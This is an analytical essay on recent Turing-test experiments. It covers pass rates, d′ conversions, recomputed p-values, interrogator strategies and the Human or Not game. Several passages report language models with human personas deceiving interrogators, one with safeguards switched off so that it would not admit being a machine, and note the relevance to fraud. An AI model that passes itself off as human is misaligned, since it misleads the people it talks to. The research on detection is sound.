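Equivalence tests are rare in this field, but *BEAGLE* (2026) includes one. In its experiment, 71 people made 852 judgements about whether records of students' work were real or came from an AI system that imitates students. The judges could read the records but not ask questions. Their d′ was 0.15, and the test showed that it was within the margin of ±0.3 (p = 0.038). A judge with a d′ of 0.3 and no bias towards either answer would be right 56% of the time. The 90% interval for d′, about 0.01 to 0.29, barely fits within the margin and excludes zero. The judges were therefore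 probably detecting something, but too little to matter by the paper's standard. Because each person made about 12 judgements, the result may be less certain than the p-value suggests.

The weaker claim that interrogators cannot pick out the human requires ruling out only win rates that are too low, so a rate above 50% does not count against it. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. With a margin of 10 points, the lower end of the 90% interval has to be above 40%. GPT-5 meets this condition, as do GPT-4.5 in both groups and LLaMa with the Prolific workers at both lengths. LLaMa's games with the students are inconclusive because the lower end is 37%.

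### Checking the published p-values

Anyone can recompute the tests in the 2026 paper from its win counts. LLaMa won 49 of 108 games, which is 0.96 standard errors below 50% (z = −0.96), as Jones and Bergen report. Their test is one-sided, meaning it checks only whether the win rate is below 50%, so the p-value is the share of the area under the bell curve to the left of −0.96. That share is 0.17, but they report 0.08, about half as much.

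The other persona p-values in the five-minute experiments are also halved. LLaMa's z of 3.43 among the Prolific workers should give a p-value of almost 1, but the paper reports 0.50. The same is true of GPT-4.5 in both groups. In the 15-minute study, the paper reports 0.92 for LLaMa and 0.99 for GPT-5, then "corrected" values of 0.46 and 0.49, although correcting for multiple tests normally raises a p-value. The p-values for the models without a persona in the Prolific games, 0.09 and 0.32, are correct.

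The conclusions stay the same. The correct p-values are further above 5% than the printed ones, so the halving made it slightly harder for the models to pass.

There is another discrepancy in the test of whether LLaMa outperformed the students. The paper gives z = −0.193 with a p-value of 0.83, but that p-value fits the z of −0.96 reported earlier for the same games. The standard error of the estimate in this kind of model is 0.193, so the paper probably gives the standard error in place of z. With either value of z, LLaMa did not outperform the students.

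### Why 73% is not indistinguishability

GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is so far above 50% that luck is a very poor explanation (p < 0.001 in both groups), and guessing by interrogators would only have lowered it toward 50%. Interpreting this result therefore doesn't require proving that GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses performed equally. However, the result also shows that GPT-4.5 differs from the human witnesses in ways that affected the interrogators' verdicts.

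Interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human 73% of the time, so reversing their verdicts would correctly identify the machine 73% of the time. That is almost as often as interrogators identified ELIZA without any reversal (77%). The interrogators had noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and people but had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. If the witnesses were statistically indistinguishable, interrogators would be right 50% of the time, with or without the reversal.

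*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) gives a formal definition of this stronger sense. One system statistically imitates another if, after any preceding conversation, the probabilities of its possible replies differ from the other's by a total of at most ε, a chosen tolerance. If ε is 0.2, even a perfect judge who saw one reply, with equal odds of human or machine, would be right at most 55% of the time. According to the paper, there is no good way to test this, since the number of possible conversations is infinite. A win rate far from 50% in either direction can refute statistical indistinguishability, but a rate of 50% cannot establish it. In the Finnish test, for instance, verdicts based on language were more often wrong than right, while those based on knowledge of language models were more often right, so the average was close to chance even though the answers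 contained usable differences.

Interrogators could not have exploited the reversal during the game. They received no feedback, so they did not know that they were usually wrong about GPT-4.5, and reversing their verdicts would have failed against ELIZA. For someone worried about deception, the important finding is still that people could not identify the human.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that a machine should never exceed 50%, and that human accuracy below 50% indicates a faulty experiment. A perfect imitation would score 50%, but a sound experiment can produce a higher rate if interrogators share mistaken expectations about how people and machines write. An error in the procedure is also less likely because the result was repeated in two different groups, both of which recognised ELIZA as a machine.

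Jones and Bergen acknowledge that a model that performs significantly differently from humans, even if "better", might have failed a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed as witnesses, interrogators might consistently pick one as the human because of personality or manner of expression. On this view, a machine that interrogators pick over a real person has still passed.

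This is a good defence of calling the result a pass, since Giunti's absolute criterion also requires only a rate of at least 50%. But GPT-4.5 is still distinguishable from the other witnesses, as a person who won 73% of such games would be. Its win rate would be within the normal human range if some people also win that often against other people. Measuring that range would require games between two human witnesses, and every game in these experiments had one human and one machine.

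## How format and length change the rate

In a 2024 experiment, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of its two-party games. In a three-party game, where they would have had to choose between GPT-4 and a real person, they would probably have picked GPT-4 only about 40% of the time. The 40% is a calculation, because GPT-4 played no three-party games in that experiment. Longer conversations should also lower the pass rate, since interrogators can ask more questions, but going from 5 to 15 minutes seems to have had only a modest effect.

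### The two-party test of 2024

Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people on Prolific and divided them at random into five groups. One group served as human witnesses. Each person in the other four groups questioned one witness for five minutes. Depending on the group, the witness was GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person from the first group.

Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. With about 100 games per witness, GPT-4's true rate could plausibly lie between 44% and 63%, and ELIZA's between 15% and 31%. Interrogators who took GPT-4 for a human were 73% confident on average, so most did not think they were guessing.

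The two-party format is easier to run, and the machine's result does not depend on how human a rival seems. In a three-party game, a machine can win because the human witness is evasive or dull. But in a two-party game, the interrogator has to compare the machine with a general idea of how people write, and that idea can change. Jones and Bergen suspect that so many real people failed because interrogators now expect good imitations, whereas people were easy to recognise when machines were poor. Two-party pass rates can therefore differ between experiments with the same model and prompt because the public has become more suspicious.

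The 77% that Jones and Bergen (2026) cite for GPT-4o comes from a follow-up to this experiment. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a replication with university students in which GPT-4o replaced GPT-4. Interrogators were right about GPT-4o in 24% of 63 games, so by this account its pass rate was 76%, with a 95% interval from about 66% to 87%. (No whole number of wins out of 63 comes to 77%, so the two papers must have rounded or counted differently.) Interpreting this high rate depends on how often the same students recognised real people, as the conversion below shows.

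### What a human rival changes

Jones and Bergen expected the three-party format to be harder for the machine. The interrogator can compare the machine with a person and knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human. A general tendency to answer "human" or "machine" therefore can't distort the result, as it can in a two-party test.

Temtsin and colleagues point out that interrogators in a five-minute three-party game have to divide the time between two witnesses. Each witness therefore gets less questioning than in a two-party game of the same length. They think this put the machines at a disadvantage, because a chatbot had fewer opportunities to show what it could do. It could just as well have helped them, since a witness who faces half as many questions has half as many chances to make a mistake.

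### Converting a two-party result

Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that d′ comes from, offers a way to estimate how a machine would do in the other format. Suppose that the interrogator's impression of how human a witness seems is a number on a single scale, and that it varies from game to game, following a bell curve. The curves for human and machine witnesses have the same width, but the human curve is centred d′ standard deviations higher.

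In a two-party test, the interrogator answers "human" when the impression exceeds some personal threshold. A three-party test needs no threshold, because the interrogator simply picks the witness who seemed more human. The verdict is wrong whenever the machine happens to make the better impression. The difference between two independent impressions varies more than a single impression does, by a factor of √2, so

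expected three-party accuracy = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ stands for the share of the standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

For GPT-4 in 2024, the human rate of 67% has a z-score of 0.44 and the pass rate of 54% has a z-score of 0.10, so d′ is 0.34. Dividing by √2 gives 0.24, and Φ(0.24) is 59.5%. Interrogators would pick the human in nearly 60% of games and GPT-4 in about 40%. The values in the last column of this table are calculated in the same way, not measured in experiments.

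| Witness in 2024 | Two-party pass rate | d′ | Calculated three-party win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54% | 0.34 | about 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 0.44 | about 38% |
| ELIZA | 22% | 1.21 | about 20% |

Most of GPT-4's drop comes from interrogators' bias towards answering "human" in the two-party games, not from interrogators becoming more perceptive. They gave that answer for 67% of the people and 54% of the GPT-4 witnesses. Without the bias, and with the same d′, GPT-4's two-party pass rate would have been about 43%, so the bias accounts for roughly 11 of the 14 points and the presence of a second witness for the other 3. A second witness helps interrogators more when the machine is weak. Averaged over humans and ELIZA, two-party interrogators were right 72.5% of the time, and their calculated three-party accuracy is about 80%.

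The formula's result also doesn't depend on how suspicious the interrogators are. The two invented groups of interrogators in the first section had pass rates of 40% and 20% but the same d′ of about 1.1, so the formula gives a three-party win rate of 22% for both.

The conversion depends on assumptions that may not hold. Human witnesses may vary more than a single persona does, which would give the two curves different widths. Interrogators with half the time per witness may form vaguer impressions, which would bring the machine's win rate closer to 50%. Seeing two conversations side by side may also reveal differences that interrogators would miss in a single conversation, which would lower the machine's win rate. With about 100 games each for GPT-4 and the human witnesses, sampling error alone could put GPT-4's calculated win rate anywhere from about 30% to 50%.

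ELIZA has played in both formats with Prolific workers, so its results allow a rough check of the calculation, which gives a three-party win rate of 20%. ELIZA won 27% of the five-minute three-party games and 17% of the fifteen-minute ones, and the margins of error around both results include 20%. The experiments used different participants at different times, so the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive.

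GPT-4o's implied win rate in three-party games depends heavily on how often the students judged real people to be human, which is unknown. If they did so 67% of the time, as the Prolific workers did, GPT-4o's 77% pass rate would imply that it wins about 58% of three-party games. If they did so 90% of the time, the same pass rate would imply that it wins only 35%.

### Reading a conversation and asking the questions

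Many experimenters collect conversations first and show judges the transcripts later, so the judges cannot follow up on a suspicious answer. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues used both this method and live judging, on very different scales, in their preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans*. Its 2025 version reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges across six tasks, from captioning pictures to chatting. The peer-reviewed article, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2026 and gives the same totals.

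For the chatting task, pairs of two people, two machines or one of each exchanged messages on a set topic such as music or films. Nobody told the human participants what their partner was or asked them to find out. A separate group of 504 judges then read the first 3 to 24 messages of these conversations and labelled each speaker as human or machine. They were right about 66% of the humans and 47% of the machines. Zhang and colleagues average the two figures into a score called imitation detectability, which was 0.57 here, on a scale where 0.5 is pure chance and 1 is perfect detection.

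Those rates correspond to a d′ of 0.34, the same as for GPT-4 in the live games of 2024. But the machines in the transcripts included BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, and two versions of GPT-3, all weaker than GPT-4. The readers did no better against these weaker machines, which suggests that being unable to ask questions made the task much harder.

Other features of the test may have helped the machines. Small talk about films gives a chatbot few chances to fail. When two copies of GPT-3 got stuck repeating a sentence or stopped too early, the researchers generated the conversation again, so judges never saw some of the most obvious failures. Detectability also varied by topic. It was 0.60 for conversations about technology and 0.53 for those about music.

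The transcripts also suggest that a human rival makes machines easier to recognise. When a person and a machine talked to each other, judges recognised 68% of the people and 56% of the machines. When two people or two machines talked to each other, judges recognised 64% of the people and 43% of the machines. These figures contradict a sentence in the preprint, which says that machines were easier to identify when talking to each other. BlenderBot passed for human 67% of the time when talking to itself and 49% of the time when talking to a person.

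Zhang and colleagues connect this to the idea that people are better at comparing speakers than at judging one alone. It is good evidence for that idea because the model is the same in both cases, although BlenderBot may also write differently when its partner is human. The judges could give both speakers the same label, so a forced choice does not explain the gap.

In another version, the researchers told judges in advance that half the responses came from humans, but this made no significant difference. Jones and Bergen's point about knowing the proportion of humans may therefore matter less than it seems, at least for transcript readers, who already answered "human" about half the time. It should matter more when interrogators strongly favor one answer, as they did in 2024.

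#### The 100% result

Zhang and colleagues built a mobile app to get closer to Turing's game. A judge put questions to one person and one machine, GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges identified the machine every time. The preprint contrasts this perfect score with the near-chance results from transcripts, but the score comes from only ten conversations, with twenty participants and an average of 2.5 exchanges each. In three of the ten, the human tried to pass for a machine instead, so GPT-3.5-Turbo pretended to be human in only seven.

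Seven correct verdicts out of seven are unlikely to be luck, since judges who were guessing would get all seven right less than 1% of the time. But the result is still compatible with a true accuracy as low as 59%, which would mean a machine win rate of 41%.

GPT-3.5-Turbo also faced live questioning in 2024 and passed half the time, so live questioning alone does not explain the result. Jones and Bergen gave it the persona of a careless young person who did not know very much, whereas one of the app's prompts made the model Mia, a 31-year-old award-winning chef whose brother was an organic farmer and whose partner was a food critic. Mia's answers had to stay under 15 words. The app's models sometimes revealed in their replies that they were AI programs. Zhang and colleagues tried to even out the length and timing of replies, but they say remaining differences may have helped the judges.

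The researchers then repeated the live test with a different model, LLaMA-3-70B, after switching off the safeguards that made it likely to admit being a machine. The 28 judges gave 188 verdicts and were no longer perfect, but they improved with more exchanges. The larger experiment is the better guide. It supports the more limited conclusion that questioning helps people catch machines, though a machine that never admits to being one can go undetected through some questioning.

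The questioner must also be able to interpret the answers. When researchers at Université Paris Cité used language models as questioners, the models recognised a lightly instructed machine in only 3 of 49 games, as Qubit reported in *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026).

### Three-party tests that GPT-4 models failed

Two other groups have tested GPT-4 models in three-party games, and interrogators identified the machine almost every time. Restrepo Echavarría's experiment produced nine correct verdicts in ten games, each seven minutes long. Temtsin and colleagues object that he gave no reason for that length and did not specify whether the interrogator questioned the two witnesses at the same time or one after the other. The second omission matters because an interrogator who questions the witnesses one after the other has to compare them from memory.

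Temtsin and colleagues ran the other experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They wanted to follow Turing's 1950 description as closely as possible, so they ran his game between a man and a woman as well as one in which GPT-4-Turbo tried to pass for a human against a real one. Neither game had a time limit, and participants could stop whenever they had made up their minds. They came to the laboratory and practised with the chat software before playing. The interrogator used a separate laptop for each witness and gave the verdict by placing a sticky note on each machine. After exclusions for server failures and misunderstood roles, there were 37 games of each kind, with 185 participants who each played once.

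Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, so its win rate was 3%, with a 95% interval that reaches up to about 14%. They told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37 games, which means that the men won 57% of the time. (One sentence in the paper's results swaps the two scores, but the abstract and the statistical tables support this reading.)

GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed Turing's own comparison, since interrogators were wrong far less often about the machine than about the man. The men's win rate did not differ significantly from 50%, so using the conventional 50% mark would have given the same result. Temtsin and colleagues still recommend running the man-woman game because it is closer to what Turing described, though they acknowledge it takes considerable effort.

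A study of GPT-4-Turbo suggests that short time limits may explain why other experiments have reported passes. Its games with the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, with a median of 12, and those between a man and a woman averaged 24. Only four games ended within five minutes. Yet the length of a game did not significantly predict whether the verdict was correct. That analysis had little chance of finding an effect for the machine, because only one verdict was wrong. Interrogators also chose when to stop, and those who found the answer quickly had no reason to continue.

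Jones and Bergen's later 15-minute games were also three-party and lasted about as long as the ones in New Zealand, but GPT-5 and LLaMa both won more than half of them. Something other than the time limit must therefore explain most of the difference. The models and prompts both differed. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, in up to two sentences, and to seldom ask a question back. The successful persona did nearly the opposite. Temtsin and colleagues' prompt also told the model to wait before answering, which a language model cannot do unless the surrounding software adds the delay. The model had to pose as a student at the interrogators' university, but the prompt contained no facts about the university.

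A poor prompt does not fully explain a win rate of 3%. ELIZA won between 17% and 27% of its games with Prolific workers, and GPT-4o won 21% without a persona. Some of those wins probably came from inattentive judges. Judges in a supervised room, with practice and no deadline, may have given hardly any careless verdicts. The setting could therefore have lowered the machine's win rate even if the extra time did not help judges identify it.

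### From five minutes to fifteen

Jones and Bergen first looked for an effect of length within their five-minute games, which interrogators could end early. Overall, interrogators were slightly more accurate in longer games, but the relationship was not significant (p = 0.17). Accuracy rose with game length for LLaMa (p = 0.0125) and fell for ELIZA (p = 0.038). The pattern was similar when length was measured in messages instead of minutes, but none of those results were significant.

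Interrogators who recognised ELIZA may have ended the game at once, leaving mostly unsure interrogators in the long games, which is a simpler explanation of the ELIZA result than extra time making people worse at spotting a 1960s program. The same problem affects any analysis in which the interrogator controls the length. Neither p-value is strong evidence. Testing the models separately as well as together means at least five tests, and a standard correction for five tests would require a p-value below 1%.

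The 15-minute replication avoids this difficulty because nobody could end a game early. Jones and Bergen recruited 205 people from Prolific, who completed 396 games. The median conversation had 22 messages, compared with 8 in the five-minute games, and the interrogator held two conversations at once. There were only three machine witnesses: ELIZA, LLaMa with the persona, and GPT-5 with the persona. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5. This table compares the replication with only the five-minute results from Prolific because students did not take part in the longer version.

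| Machine witness | Win rate, up to 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% (147 games) | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% (150 games) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 65% (139 games) | 56% (151 games) |
| ELIZA | 27% (73 games) | 17% (95 games) |

The two persona models still passed, so a lack of time cannot fully explain the earlier passes. Within the replication, the number of messages in a game had no detectable effect on accuracy (p > 0.5 for every machine).

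GPT-5's win rate in the longer game was 59%, 17 points below GPT-4.5's 76% in the shorter one. Temtsin and colleagues note the narrower margin and ask whether it would disappear with more time, but they acknowledge that the change of model could be responsible. Only LLaMa and ELIZA played at both lengths. In the longer game, LLaMa's win rate fell by 9 points and ELIZA's by 11.

Neither drop is significant on its own, with p-values of about 0.11 and 0.10 in a simple comparison of the two rates, but combining them gives a p-value of about 0.02. This is weak evidence that interrogators did somewhat better in the longer games, because the participants in those games were different people, recruited later, and may have been more careful or more familiar with chatbots. Randomly assigning people to 5 or 15 minutes would show whether the extra time makes a difference.

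In transcripts collected by Zhang and colleagues, judges also became slightly better at recognising both humans and machines as they read more of a conversation, up to 24 messages. The pattern was similar in conversations of 48 messages, where recent models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 passed for human slightly less often than in shorter ones.

If every message gave an independent piece of evidence, d′ would grow with the square root of the number of messages, so going from 8 to 22 messages would multiply it by about 1.7. ELIZA's three-party win rates imply a d′ of 0.85 in the short games and 1.36 in the long ones, a factor of 1.6. This is close to the predicted increase, but with so few games the match may be a coincidence.

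LLaMa does not fit this pattern. Prolific workers chose it over the human in most of the five-minute games, so its d′ was below zero. More evidence of the same kind would have made interrogators more confident in the wrong answer and raised LLaMa's win rate, but the rate fell towards 50%. If the drop is real, the later messages must have contained evidence against the machine that was missing from the first few, such as a contradiction or a repetitive style.

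### Beyond fifteen minutes

GPT-5 and LLaMa have not played longer games in this series of experiments. Jones and Bergen propose tests of an hour or several hours, which would be stricter and show how well a model could keep up a fraud that depends on long contact with the victim. In a 15-minute game, the interrogator has only about seven and a half minutes for each witness. In the New Zealand experiment, which had no time limit, 90% of the games with a machine ended within about 23 minutes.

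In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Their rules call for a much longer test, in which three judges each interview one machine and three humans for two hours apiece. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the three humans.

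This test combines features of both formats. Each candidate receives a separate verdict, as in a two-party test, but the judges also meet real people and must compare them with the machine. Each judge spends 16 times as long with the machine as an interrogator in a 15-minute game does. Results from 5-minute or 15-minute tests can't be converted to that length, because the formula for d′ adjusts only for format and no measurements show how detection grows over two hours.

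The bet requires far more conversation per verdict than any of these experiments, but it yields only three verdicts on the machine. If the judges decide independently, a machine with a 30% chance of convincing each judge would convince at least two of the three about 22% of the time, and a machine with a 50% chance would do so half the time. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely, but it comes from the same three judges.

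## Who asks the questions and how

A machine's win rate also depends on who asks the questions. In five-minute, three-party games with the same persona, LLaMa-3.1-405B won 45% of the time when psychology students asked the questions and 65% when people from Prolific did.

### Students and Prolific workers

The students recognised all six machines more often than the Prolific workers did. These are the win rates that Jones and Bergen report for each group:

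| Machine witness | Persona | Students | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | none | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | no | 17% | 25% |

The gap between students and Prolific workers is significant on its own only for LLaMa (p is about 0.002 with the persona and 0.02 without it). The gap for GPT-4.5 with the persona could easily be chance. Over all their games, though, the students picked the human 61% of the time and the Prolific workers 47%. Both groups met nearly the same mix of machines, so there is little doubt that they differed.

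The Prolific workers may have been less attentive and guessed more. That could explain why ELIZA did better with them, but guessing cannot raise a pass rate from below 50% to well above it, as happened with LLaMa and the persona. Many Prolific workers must have found LLaMa more convincing than the human witness.

The human witnesses also differed. Everyone took turns as interrogator and witness, so students questioned other students and Prolific workers questioned other Prolific workers. If the students seemed more human in a chat, the machines would have won less often against them even if both groups were equally good interrogators. To separate the two explanations, students would have to question Prolific workers and Prolific workers would have to question students.

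### Whether campus knowledge explains the gap

Jones and Bergen suggest that the students did better because they had more in common. They could check whether a witness knew the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. A language model would struggle with such questions, although its prompt listed the psychology courses on offer.

The researchers' analysis suggests that this is not the main explanation. When they compared games in which interrogators used the same strategy, the students were more accurate than the Prolific workers with all but one strategy. The gaps were largest for questions about current events and for logic and mathematics, and knowing the campus does not help an interrogator judge the answer to a mathematics question. The students asked more logic and mathematics questions, while Prolific workers were more likely to ask about emotions or to ask the witness to say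 something taboo. But this difference cannot explain much of the gap if students also did better when both groups asked the same kind of question.

Campus knowledge may still have helped, because one game could involve several strategies. An interrogator who set an arithmetic problem may also have chatted about classes. Students who ask about each other's day are likely to end up talking about campus life, even if nobody is testing for it. But the student witnesses would also have an advantage with nearly every strategy if they were simply more convincing. Pairing students with witnesses from a distant university would test this better, since those witnesses would be similar in age and habits but would not know the campus.

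Whatever the students' advantage was, it did not protect them from GPT-4.5 with the persona, which they usually chose over a fellow student.

### What interrogators asked

Most interrogators chatted. Jones and Bergen classified the strategies in each game, and a game could fall into several categories:

- small talk about the witness's day, home or job, in 61% of games;
- social and emotional questions, for example about opinions, feelings or humour, in 50%;
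- asking directly whether the witness was human, or accusing it of being a machine, in 19%;
- questions about the witness's situation, such as the weather or the chat window, in 13%;
- questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, in 12%.

Turing's examples included arithmetic and chess, which belong to the rarest category. Jones and Bergen think that people may have come to see social intelligence as the hardest human quality for a machine to imitate, now that computers excel at logic and calculation. That is plausible, but strangers usually begin a conversation with small talk, so some interrogators may have chatted out of habit, not because they thought it would be hard for machines.

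Interrogators' reasons for their verdicts were similarly informal, and many reported only a feeling. The second-largest group of reasons (23%), after linguistic style, concerned the interaction itself, such as whether the witness avoided questions or the conversation flowed.

These categories are fairly loose. Two people labelled the games in the 2024 two-party experiment, and Jones and Bergen measured their agreement at 0.67 for strategies and 0.49 for reasons, where 1 means identical labels. For the three-party games they used GPT-4o instead, because earlier work indicated that it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Small talk occurred in only 36% of the 2024 games, but the change of labeller makes it hard to tell how much interrogators' behaviour had changed. The share of knowledge and reasoning questions, 13%, was almost the same in both experiments.

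### Questions that went with correct verdicts

In the three-party games, interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried to make the witness abandon its instructions, though both approaches were uncommon. They tended to be least accurate when they asked about the weather or about human experiences, such as being in love. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a great deal of writing about such experiences, so they may describe them easily.

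In 2024, however, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, compared with about 60% in all games. The figure was 78% for those who asked about logic or mathematics and 80% for those who accused the witness of being an AI. Newer models may be better at discussing human experiences, or the 2024 result may have been partly luck. Either way, questions that work well in one experiment may not work in the next.

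None of these figures shows that a question caused a correct verdict. Interrogators usually make an accusation after they become suspicious, for example, so the correct judgement may lead to the question. Jones and Bergen also note that people who try unusual approaches may simply be better interrogators.

The mix of machines can also make strange messages seem more effective than they are. Suppose ELIZA and GPT-4.5 with the persona each play 100 games, and interrogators recognise ELIZA in 77 of them and GPT-4.5 in 27. ELIZA's odd replies lead interrogators to type something strange in 30 of its games, but they do so in only 10 of GPT-4.5's. Even if the strange messages had no effect on any verdict, interrogators would be right in nearly 65% of the games that contained them and 49% of the others, because most of the strange messages went to ELIZA, which was easier to recognise.

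An experiment could settle the matter by telling randomly chosen interrogators to use a particular strategy. Jones and Bergen propose this, but in their own games interrogators could ask what they liked.

The reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts have the same limitation. Interrogators were most accurate when they cited how directly a witness handled questions, or the witness's ignorance of something an AI would be expected to know. Such ignorance is hard for a language model to fake, since it must predict which facts an ordinary person would not know.

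### What did not predict accuracy

People who said they knew a lot about language models were no better than others at recognising them. Jones and Bergen predicted in 2024 that they would be better, but found no effect (p = 0.87). In the later five-minute games, neither knowledge nor frequent chatbot use had a consistent effect, and in the 15-minute games, neither predicted accuracy.

Older interrogators were significantly less accurate in 2024 (p = 0.025), but age had no significant effect in the three-party experiments. The student experiment was very unlikely to detect an age effect, because most of the students were within two years of 21. The two experiments with Prolific workers, whose average age was about 40, are more informative.

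A few other variables were related to accuracy in only one of the two groups. Among the Prolific workers, women were less accurate than men, and people who considered AI more intelligent were less accurate than others. Among the students, those who thought they had done well generally had. Testing so many variables in two groups will occasionally produce a significant result by chance.

The experiments provide stronger evidence against a large advantage for people who know about AI than against a small one. Participants rated their own knowledge, which is a crude measure, and four verdicts per person are too few to measure individual skill well. In the five-minute experiments, 213 people completed four games as interrogator. If all of them had tossed coins, about 13 would have been right every time, so a few exceptional interrogators could have taken part without being identifiable.

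Interrogators' confidence did not reliably predict whether they were right either. Confident verdicts about ELIZA and GPT-4o were correct more often than hesitant ones, but confident verdicts about GPT-4.5 with the persona were correct less often.

### Experts, payment and practice

Specialists in AI might do better than people who only describe themselves as knowledgeable. Zhang and colleagues had 33 AI experts judge finished answers and transcripts in their language tasks. The experts recognised machine-made answers more often than other judges did, and were not significantly better or worse at recognising human ones. This suggests that they were better at telling the two apart, since judges who were only more suspicious would also have mistaken more humans for machines. But with only 33 experts, the study could have missed a modest drop in accuracy about humans.

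The experts could not ask questions, so the result may not carry over to live conversation. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, had expert judges hold live conversations, but it ended in 2020, before ChatGPT appeared. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI and psychology in future.

They also propose rewarding interrogators for correct verdicts, but have not yet tried this. The Prolific workers in the five-minute experiment received $13.75 for a session of about 50 minutes whether they were right or wrong, and the students received course credit. Someone deciding whether to send money to a stranger has a stronger reason to be careful, so these win rates may overstate how often machines would deceive people in that situation. But that person may not suspect a machine at all, whereas every interrogator knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine.

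Practice with feedback has had little measurable effect on judges who read finished material. Zhang and colleagues trained some judges by telling them after each answer whether they had been right, then tested them without feedback. Accuracy rose slightly, but not significantly, in the language tasks. The training was short, with around 40 examples for picture captions, so longer practice might still help.

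Evidence on the effect of practice is weaker for live conversation. Players on the public website that Jones and Bergen ran in 2023 learned after each round whether the witness was a human or an AI, so regular visitors were practising with feedback. But they chose how often to play, and better players may have been more likely to continue. In the later three-party experiments, participants learned their results only after the last round. Those recruited through Prolific still became more accurate over successive rounds (p = 0.03), but students did not.

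Jones and Bergen examined frequent chatbot use in live games and found that it made no consistent difference, but they did not examine payment or special expertise. People who work with AI-written text every day might still be good at recognising it in a finished article. That is a different task, because a reader can take time to study a long passage, while an interrogator sees a few short messages from a model instructed to avoid its usual style.

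### "Human or Not"

The largest live test took place in the spring of 2023, when AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that develops language models, released an online game in which each player talked for two minutes with another player or a chatbot. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 1.5 million users and 10 million guesses in the first month. The company later counted over 15 million conversations.

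In this two-party test, players took turns writing messages of up to 100 characters, with 20 seconds for each. A chat usually contained four or five messages from each side. The chatbots ran on several models, including GPT-4 and AI21's own Jurassic-2, and played many different characters. Some received local news and weather reports, and some left the chat if the player wrote something offensive.

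Players were right in 68% of all games. They recognised 73% of the humans and 60% of the chatbots, so the chatbots' pass rate was 40%. These accuracy rates imply that chatbots were the partner in about 38% of the games, although according to the paper, players faced an AI at least half the time. Players may have abandoned conversations with chatbots before giving a verdict more often than they did with humans.

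Jannai and colleagues liken the 68% to Turing's 70% forecast, but his forecast was for a choice between two witnesses. The game's two rates give a d′ of 0.87, which the conversion used earlier for GPT-4 turns into a three-party accuracy of about 73%, just above Turing's figure. Players also had less than half of Turing's five minutes, and some pretended to be chatbots for fun, which made the humans harder to recognise.

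#### How players tried to tell

Jannai and colleagues identified conversations in which players used particular strategies and reported how often those players were right. The last column of this table is calculated from their figures.

| Players who | Right about humans | Right about chatbots | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| played in any way (average) | 73% | 60% | 0.87 |
| were very polite | 80.9% | 52.2% | 0.93 |
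| discussed social media trends | 79.7% | 55.4% | 0.97 |
| used phrases typical of chatbots | 80.5% | 54.6% | 0.98 |
| made requests that AI usually refuses | 74.8% | 64.9% | 1.05 |
| were rude or vulgar | 76.2% | 63.6% | 1.06 |

Polite players were no worse than average at telling chatbots from humans, but they answered "human" more often, so they were right about more humans and fewer chatbots. The same was true of players who discussed social media trends. Rude players were somewhat better at telling the two apart, although they may have turned rude because they already suspected a chatbot.

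Rudeness also made players seem more human. Partners recognised rude people as human 86.7% of the time and very polite people 69.2% of the time. Vulgar chatbots passed in about 48% of their games, 8 percentage points more than chatbots in general.

Other popular strategies failed because the developers had prepared for them. Many players treated spelling mistakes as a sign of a human, but the developers had told some chatbots to make them. Players who commented on spelling recognised only 54.7% of the chatbots. Questions about opinions, religion and personal relationships left the rate at around 60%, while questions about geopolitical conflicts raised it to 68%. Players also asked their partners to spell words backwards, which was hard for the models of the time because they process text in chunks larger than single letters. Jannai and colleagues call this effective but give no success rate.

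Players who imitated chatbots usually failed to fool their partners, who judged them human 75.3% of the time, slightly more often than they judged other people human. The players most often mistaken for chatbots had commonly copied replies from chatbots they had met in earlier games. AI21 Labs reports that, with practice, players came to associate stereotypically robotic messages with people who were joking, which is some evidence that players learned from the game.

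Accuracy also differed among the countries with the most players. Players in France were right 71.3% of the time and those in India 63.5%. One of the most common messages from humans was a French catchphrase from TikTok, so French players may have recognised one another through shared culture, as the San Diego students may have. However, the game steered people towards English, and differences in fluency could also have affected the conversations and the verdicts.

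With millions of games, sampling error is negligible, but the players were volunteers who could take part as often as they liked. The models and prompts also varied from game to game, so the 40% is not the pass rate of any one system. It is best treated as a record of how chatbots did in two-minute games in 2023.

### Programs as judges

Simple programs can outperform people at judging whether a human or a machine wrote a finished text. To build such judges, Zhang and colleagues first used a language model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar texts receive similar values. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard statistical method for sorting examples into two groups, to separate human text from machine text, and tested it on examples held back from training.

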